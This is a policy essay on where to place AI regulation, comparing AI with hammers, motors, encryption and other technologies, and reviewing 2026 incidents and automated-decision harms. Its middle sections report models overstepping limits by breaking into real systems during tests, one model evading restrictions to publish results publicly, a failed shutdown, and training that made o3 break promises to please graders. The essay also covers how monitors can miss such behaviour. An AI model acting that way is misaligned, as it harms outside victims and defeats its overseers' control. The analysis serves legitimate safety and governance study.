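In Perault's analogy, the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and leaves the hammer's maker alone. No US statute deals specifically with making hammers, but makers can be liable for defective ones. In 1969, a steel chip flew off a hammer into the eye of Richard Hagenbuch, the mechanic using it. Part of the hammer's head had lost carbon during forging, which left it soft and prone to crack. In *Hagenbuch v. Snap-On Tools Corp* (1972), a federal court in New Hampshire held the manufacturer and the seller strictly liable, so Hagenbuch did not have to prove that either had been careless. The court assigned him 20% of the fault because he had kept using the hammer after it had already chipped.

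Regulators can also act before anyone gets hurt. In August 2010 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2010) announced a voluntary recall of about 15,000 sledgehammers whose heads could come loose, although it knew of no injuries.

Neither the lawsuit nor the recall would help the victim of a hammer attack. Perault's analogy therefore holds for deliberate misuse of a sound tool, but it is little guide to a tool that fails. The stranger's fraud in the hiring example is like the attack, while a model that breaks into websites during testing is closer to the hammer that chips.

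### Electric motors and the component rule

The electric motor is a better comparison, because motors, like models, go into other companies' products. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an attack on SB 1047, Ng points out that a motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

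US law already protects motor makers from most liability for harm caused by machines that use their motors. In 1979 Yong Lee, who owned a market in California, lost her hand and part of her forearm in a meat grinder. She sued the maker of the grinder's motor, arguing that a brake would have stopped it sooner. In *Lee v. Electric Motor Division* (1985), the California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the motor was a standard product without defects, and the grinder's designer had chosen it without asking the motor maker for advice. The court also found that the motor maker had no duty to warn Lee, since it was obvious that motors do not stop instantly.

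Lawyers call this the component parts doctrine. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) adopted the wording of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. The seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- the component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm;
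- the seller takes a substantial part in fitting the component into the product's design, this makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it does not by itself count as substantial participation, but helping to redesign the product around the part can. Courts draw this line mainly because of cost, since a supplier responsible for every finished product would need an expert in each customer's business.

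If courts applied this rule to AI, the developer of a sound model would not be liable for the start-up's biased rankings unless the developer's engineers had helped design the tool. The rule would treat a model that obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages differently, because the defect is in the model itself and is passed on to every product that uses it. The motor analogy therefore supports Ng's position on ordinary applications but is compatible with some duties on developers. Ng was also criticizing an earlier version of SB 1047; the final version required developers to take reasonable care.

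The rule is harder to apply to a model than to a motor. Engineers know what a sound motor does, but there is no agreed test for a sound general-purpose model. The danger in Lee's case was also obvious, whereas a deployer may not know what a model can do. Courts sometimes require more of the manufacturer when a danger is hidden. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the US Supreme Court required a manufacturer to warn when its product needs an added part that is likely to make the whole dangerous, it has reason to know this, and it has no reason to think users will realise. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that the case concerned Navy equipment that needed asbestos. The ruling covers only maritime law. California's highest court has not decided whether the component defence is limited to interchangeable products, according to the Judicial Council of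 California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. A frontier model may not be interchangeable with a rival's in the way a standard motor is.

The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, also argues against compute thresholds by comparing them to regulating motors by horsepower. Ng accepts that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but notes that either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He would instead apply stricter rules to applications with more users, which would cover the developers of the most popular chatbots.

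Governments sometimes regulate by power. EU rules restrict young motorcyclists to less powerful machines. In the United States, the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) sets minimum efficiencies for electric motors according to their horsepower, with compliance due from June 2027. For one common type, the minimum is 85.5% at 1 horsepower and 96.2% at 100. This rule concerns energy, not safety, so it does not refute Ng, but it shows that regulating a component makes sense when the problem is the same in every use, as an inefficient motor wastes electricity whatever machine it drives.

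### Internet protocols

Perault writes that the Scientific and Advanced Technology Act of 1992 helped start the internet boom without burdening TCP/IP, the rules that computers use to exchange data. The Act let commercial networks connect to NSFNET, a network funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Congress allows commercial networks to connect to the Internet*. The Foundation had made TCP/IP compulsory on NSFNET, so a government requirement contributed to the protocol's success.

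Engineers needed no licence to write a protocol, as Perault says, but regulators later put duties on the companies that run networks. The Federal Communications Commission's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended a law on assisting wiretaps to broadband providers and many internet phone services. In June 2024 the commission proposed requiring broadband providers to write plans to fix long-standing security weaknesses in the protocol that routes traffic between networks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024). The commission based its authority mainly on an order that a federal appeals court set aside in January 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

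The comparison with protocols fits open-weight models best. A protocol is a published text that anyone can use and no company can switch off. A hosted model is more like a broadband service, because a company runs it and can refuse a customer.

### Rules for the machine and rules for the operator

American steamboat law shows how a government can end up regulating both a machine and its use. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, describes three attempts by Congress. In 1838 it required inspections and "suitable" lifeboats, but did not define a safe boiler or a suitable lifeboat. In 1852 it set standards for boilers and required pilots and engineers to hold licences. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 passengers aboard, killing an estimated 1,700 people. Its boiler had been badly repaired, and the boat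 was grossly overloaded. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, which could also limit passenger numbers.

The article concludes that AI laws must cover use as well as development. The *Sultana* steamboat disaster supports this conclusion, since the boat had a faulty boiler and was carrying too many passengers. But local officials had failed to enforce existing boiler rules, so the disaster supports the need for competent inspectors at least as strongly.

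Modern car law also has several parts. In the United States, federal standards cover the vehicle, states license the driver, and traffic laws govern how people drive. Manufacturers must recall defective vehicles. They certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal standards, whereas in the EU a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, tightened a law of 1861. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896. Some commentators blame the act for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, though nobody can know how the industry would have grown without it. The act regulated driving, not manufacture, although people cite it as a warning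 against regulating technology. Its main fault was that it applied the same rules to 14-ton steam engines and, later, to cars weighing about a ton. Compute thresholds draw a similar complaint, that they treat very different models alike.

Aircraft law puts more duties on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it, and certifies airlines and pilots separately. It also certifies engine designs separately, even though one engine may power several kinds of aircraft. This is a direct exception to Ng's argument about motors, but a limited one, because all these engines do roughly the same job. Certification can also fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress tightened the certification system in 2020.

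American drug regulation began with disclosure. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited false statements about ingredients, but the Supreme Court ruled that it did not prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure. A manufacturer could sell a useless cancer remedy if the label listed the contents accurately. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan has a similar weakness, because an accurately described plan may still be ineffective. The meat inspection law of the same year supports the complaint that AI rules could favor large companies. The largest meatpackers came to support the law once taxpayers were to pay for inspection, and it made it harder for smaller companies to compete.

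The US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for particular conditions before sale, but doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. Off-label prescribing relies on a trained professional to judge the new use, and most chatbot users have no such person. Approval also requires a defined condition to test against. *How should AI be regulated?* argues that most products have effects too diffuse for a drug-style trial, and that technical standards negotiated among the companies and people affected would be better.

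Chemicals are closer to general-purpose models, since one substance can have hundreds of uses. EU law requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne a year, and requires more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Like training computation, tonnage is a crude measure of danger, because a gram of one substance can do more harm than a tonne of another. So regulators also restrict particular substances in particular uses. The first major US chemicals law, from 1976, worked badly. It left about 60,000 existing substances on the market without requiring new tests, and in 1991 a court struck down most of the government's ban on asbestos. Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EU AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market carries a similar risk of leaving existing products untested.

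### Pathogens and encryption

These product approval systems all assume that the serious danger begins when a product is released. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) argues that this is wrong for advanced AI, which could do harm while its developer is still testing it. The break-ins of 2026 have since supported his argument. Korzekwa also doubts that tests can show how a finished model will behave. He cites an experiment in which simulated organisms were removed if they reproduced quickly in a test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped reproducing there, so they escaped removal.

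Laws on dangerous pathogens deal with risks inside the laboratory. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can keep listed agents such as anthrax bacteria, and staff with access need a security check. Possessing the agents triggers these duties, whatever the laboratory intends to do with them. The duties offer less protection against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at an Army laboratory.

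Files are harder to control than bacteria, as the United States found with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government originally treated nearly all encryption as a munition. As a general policy, companies could export commercial products only with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try:

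56-bit keys compared with 40-bit keys = 2^(56 − 40) = 65,536 times as many

In 1996 the US government allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to develop a way for third parties, such as the police, to recover the key. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption with any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The Department of Commerce (2000) also relaxed restrictions on publicly available encryption source code, including code posted on the internet.

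Export controls on encryption failed partly because foreign companies were selling comparable products. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* says that the government conceded in 1999 that its rules were out of step with the internet economy. Courts also disagreed about whether the constitutional protection of speech covered encryption code. This history is a warning for AI rules that rely on technical thresholds or try to control files that others can supply. But strong encryption protects its users, and the government mainly feared being unable to read messages, so the failure of these controls is a poor argument for publishing an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic.

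### Where AI models fit

The table compares these technologies by four features that affect where a duty will work. The entries are rough, and the worst case for AI is disputed.

| Technology | Can the maker foresee the uses? | Can it intervene after sale? | Worst misuse | Number of makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Mostly | Only by recall | A few deaths | Many |
| Electric motor | Only in general | Only by recall | Depends on the machine | Many |
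| Internet protocol | Only in general | Hardly | Widespread network attacks | Few authors, many users of the text |
| Car | Yes | By recall or software update | Dozens of deaths | Dozens |
| Airliner | Yes | Yes, through repairs and updates | Thousands of deaths | Very few |
| Medicine | Mostly | By warning or withdrawal | Many deaths | Hundreds |
| Industrial chemical | Partly | By stopping supply | Thousands of deaths | Thousands |
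| Dangerous pathogen | Mostly | Hardly, once it spreads | An epidemic | Few registered laboratories |
| Strong encryption | Only in general | Hardly, once copied | Hidden crime and spying | Many |
| Hosted frontier model | Only in general | Yes, by retraining, monitoring or cutting off access | Possibly an epidemic or a major cyberattack | Few |
| Open-weight frontier model | Only in general | Hardly, once copied | The same | Few, though anyone can modify it |

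A hosted frontier model resembles a motor in its range of uses, but its developer has far more control after sale than a motor maker does. Because there are so few developers, regulators could practically supervise them as closely as they supervise aircraft manufacturers. The component rule suggests that businesses that design products for hiring, lending and similar uses should bear most of the responsibility for those uses, as long as the model is sound and its developer did not help design the products.

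Before an open-weight model is released, the best precedent is the control of pathogens in laboratories, because the developer can control access to the weights in much the same way. After release, the best precedent is encryption software, because the weights are about as hard to recall.

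## Risks that rules on uses cannot reach

Laws on pathogens apply inside the laboratory because an accident there can start an epidemic. In 2026 AI developers had laboratory accidents of their own, when models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. A rule on uses has little to say about such accidents. It is also weak against tendencies that users cannot see, and against people who mean to break the law anyway. (Stolen training secrets and groups of small models, discussed earlier, escape it for similar reasons.)

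### Before any deployment

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. It found a fourth in August. In these tests a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers run them to measure a model's hacking ability, so they leave out safeguards that the released version would have. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the exercises.

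Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing malicious software that 15 outside systems installed and then getting into a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also explained away good evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

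It is hard to say who the deployer was. Anthropic chose the models and wrote their instructions, while the partner built the environment. Under the AI Act, Anthropic could arguably be the deployer of its own model, but testing a model is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. A legislature could add it, but the new rule would apply mostly to developers and would in effect be a developer duty.

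A duty on anyone who runs a frontier model without its usual safeguards would be better than a duty on developers alone. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The narrower duty would not have governed that decision.

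Existing law covers these break-ins poorly. US computer crime law generally punishes people who intentionally gain unauthorised access, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have intended that. The victims could sue for negligence, but only after they had been harmed.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July had even less to do with a customer. The company never meant to release the model mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Copies of the model had gained unintended internet access during training, and a team inside the company saw signs of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were, and testing resumed. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, after the models had spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. Part of the failure was therefore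 organisational, since one team had information that another needed.

OpenAI tightened its security and announced the changes on 18 August. On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to be offline, sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

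The failed shutdown is more worrying than the question put to a chatbot, which is a small offence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, took the escape as a sign that the August measures had been insufficient. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

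No law forced OpenAI to pause, as opponents of new rules can fairly point out. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume.

### Inside the developer

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Staff might have the model write code, run experiments or search company files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release to customers.

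OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what can go wrong at this stage. The company gave some staff access to a model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up when restrictions blocked them, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the new model's persistence.

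OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. This is a reason not to ban internal deployment, because a limited trial among monitored staff exposed a problem that customers would otherwise have discovered.

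The EU AI Act covers internal deployment only in part. Its duties on models depend on the model being placed on the market. Under recital 97, a developer's use of its own model for purely internal processes does not count as placing it on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. If the developer sells the model, the safety duties can also cover the period before release, because the European Commission's guidelines treat the model's life as beginning with its main training run. A research model that its developer never sells may stay outside the Act altogether, even if it is more capable than any model on sale.

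Rules on uses cover some of what a developer does internally. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to rank its own job applicants in Europe, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, as they would to any employer. They would not apply if the company used the same model to write its security software.

The three American state laws go further, because their duties extend to the risks of in-house use. But these duties concern disasters that cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the break-ins of 2026 did far less harm than that.

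One provision of SB 53 could apply sooner. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The requirement applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the one in July might qualify, since a hacking test isn't designed to provoke deception, but a developer could dispute whether the increase in risk was material.

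None of the three state laws makes a developer prove that a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI has since argued for something similar in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause. The paper calls for a requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Tendencies formed in training

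In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, as the developer hopes, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described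 only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had a coding job that it could finish only by using that tool. The table gives the share of each copy's roughly 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Copy taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
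|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law. The results changed comparatively little when the invented documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

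Højmark and colleagues checked the method by testing it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

The study shows that ordinary training for ability can produce this tendency, and that it can be strong. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, so we cannot infer from the results how often the o3 that customers used would have broken a promise. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests.

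A deployer would have great difficulty finding this problem. The start-up in the hiring example can test its tool on old applications, but a model that has learned to please graders may do especially well on a test. Human review would catch some bad results, and activity logs might reveal a broken promise, but neither would show whether good behaviour would continue once the checks stopped. Højmark and colleagues needed unfinished versions of the model to trace the change, which they had because some of them worked at OpenAI. This is an especially clear case for putting a duty on the developer, because no customer could have done the study.

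### People who ignore the law

The threat of punishment works on people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Suppose a fraudster can make $50,000 from AI-written messages and has a 2% chance of being caught. For a fine to outweigh the gain, it would have to exceed:

$50,000 ÷ 0.02 = $2.5 million

If the fraudster owns only $20,000, the threat of losing it all amounts to an expected loss of $400. Prison can make up some of the difference, but not if the police cannot identify the offender or the offender lives in a country that will not hand over suspects.

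The problem is worse when the harm is irreversible, because even a successful prosecution comes too late. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Attackers who expect to die in the attack also have no reason to fear a sentence.

Criminal law covers attempt, conspiracy and the possession of certain pathogens without permission, so the police can arrest someone who is still preparing a crime. But they first need a warning, and the company hosting a model may be the only one to see that person's early questions. Requiring the company to refuse or report them can obstruct someone whom no penalty would deter. It does not stop someone who downloads another model, perhaps one published in a country without such a requirement.

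How much current models would help that person is disputed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is valuable evidence because it measured what people did at the bench instead of how well a model answered questions. It supports the case for guarding materials and laboratories rather than regulating models.

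However, a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. If each group has about 76 people and 10% of novices complete the tasks without AI, about 22% would have to complete them with AI for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that newer model as having reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. That classification is a developer's judgement about a model's abilities and does not replace a trial with people. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and measure different things. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further argument about the old result.

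### Whether tests before release would do better

Rules on models would not necessarily work either, because many of them depend on testing before release, and in 2026 such tests missed a good deal. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

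Anthropic has since built a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion does not prove that a model changes its behaviour, but the worst case is easy to work out. Imagine a model that would misbehave in 5% of real situations and never does so when it suspects a test. In a test of 100 scenarios, only four would be informative:

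chance of seeing no misbehaviour if the model never suspects a test = 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

chance of seeing none if it suspects a test in 96 scenarios = 0.95^4 ≈ 81%

A regulator who relied on that test would probably approve the model.

Testing is still worth requiring because a bad result is a sound reason to stop a release, even though a good result is weaker grounds for going ahead. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned release, because the model had become more persistent but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour.

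Duties that began well before release would have been more useful for the accidents of 2026. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and OpenAI's September run would have ended sooner with a working shutdown. An inspector can check both safeguards without first deciding how a model would behave outside a test. Monitoring is less dependable, though monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation was persuasive.

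Investigating an accident is harder than checking a switch. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined the July incident with OpenAI's cooperation, had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data. A government inspector would face the same difficulties, probably with fewer staff who understand the material.

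These precautions are expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A developer that takes such precautions while its rivals do not has an incentive to cut back, and a legal duty on all developers would remove much of that incentive.

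## Harms that rules on models cannot reach

Strict duties on frontier developers would not cover many harmful automated decisions. Some of the worst so far came from software far simpler than a frontier model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly calculated welfare debts by dividing people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight.

### Benefits

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered them to repay their allowances in full, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a program that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking, without the reasons for their scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

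The program helped choose which families to investigate, but it did not set the penalty. The tax administration read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a few hundred euros of childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019.

About 69,500 parents later applied for redress, and the applicants who qualified had received €40,400 on average by the end of 2025. The harm also spread beyond the parents, and a progress report from the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) describes further schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

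Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed yearly earnings. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

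assumed income = (13 × A$1,000) ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$2,600

This person owed nothing, but Robodebt required people to disprove their debts, often with payslips from years before. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law.

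Robodebt's averaging used no trained model, so no rule on models could have applied to it. Even a law on AI uses might not have covered it. The EU AI Act lists decisions on public benefits as high-risk, but recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch program, which learned from past cases, would probably count as AI. The Act will require public bodies to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. An assessment like that might have exposed the program's use of nationality.

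In both countries, the most useful rules would have required the agency to confirm that its method was lawful, show people how it had calculated a figure, and prove a debt before collecting it. A legislature can apply these requirements to all automated decisions without defining AI.

### Hiring

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. A federal judge has refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

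Workday is in the position of the start-up in the hiring example. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against the company. In two filings on 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider claims that could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, because each employer switches the screening features on, configures them and decides whom to reject. It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

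Much of the dispute is about missing records. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The data that the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A fair test would compare rejection rates by age among all applicants, with and without the features.

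A law could make that test possible by requiring the vendor to build a log of which applicants the tool scored, and the employer to keep the log with enough information to check for age bias. New York City's audit law for hiring tools covers race and sex but not age. Testing a base model for help with weapons or cyberattacks would not detect age bias in hiring.

### Health insurance

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, tells the story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* and blames nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them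 with about six million earlier patients.

Such a prediction could help a hospital plan a discharge. According to Potter, the problem was how managers used it. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is consistent with the families' account, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of the program from that of the targets.

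People often quote an error rate of 90% for nH Predict. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If each patient had one denial, then for every 100,000 denials:

appeals = 100,000 × 0.002 = 200

reversals = 200 × 0.9 = 180

The appeals show that at least 0.18% of all denials were wrong, but they reveal very little about the 99,800 that were not appealed. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, in which case the share of all denials that were wrong is below 90%. An insurer or regulator could estimate that share by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials. A sample of 1,000 would give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points. Requiring insurers to do this would cost little and would be more informative than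 any test of the program alone.

The court allowed only contract claims to go ahead, because federal law overrode several of the state-law claims. The central question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on insurance claims. In March 2026 the court therefore ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on how nH Predict works, staff incentives and the company's AI review board's oversight of the tool, but not the source code or underlying data. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for cover that did not include the promised review.

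An insurer could avoid this kind of claim in future by promising less. A statute that requires a physician to make the decision would protect patients better, as long as managers could not punish physicians for disagreeing with the software. Under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case will not be ready for trial before about December 2027.

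### Driverless cars

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on city streets.

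California could ban the cars from one kind of road because its permits already cover the conditions in which they drive. A manufacturer must define an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather, hours and areas in which its system is designed to drive properly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covered all road types, speed limits and hours, and included rain and fog but not widespread snow or ice. A manufacturer needs the DMV's approval before it expands its driving area, according to the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2026). New state rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars during an incident, Sierra Daily News reports.

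A compute threshold could not have produced Waymo's freeway ban, because the computation used to train a car's software is the same whichever road the car is on. Under the ban, Waymo must also provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

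Still, the permit system did not prevent the incidents. The DMV had approved freeway driving, and similar incursions in May had already led Waymo to pause freeway service in several cities and make corrections. The case is also simpler than most because Waymo both develops the system and operates the cars. If it sold the system to a taxi company, the DMV could take the taxis off the freeway, but only Waymo could repair the software.

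### Intimate deepfakes

A program that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude needs very little general ability. It keeps the face and background and fills in a plausible body, using patterns from its training images. It needs no ability to reason or plan, and no information about the person beyond the photograph.

The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released in 2022, shows how little computation this takes. According to its model card, training took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, whose peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. Assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak:

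150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations

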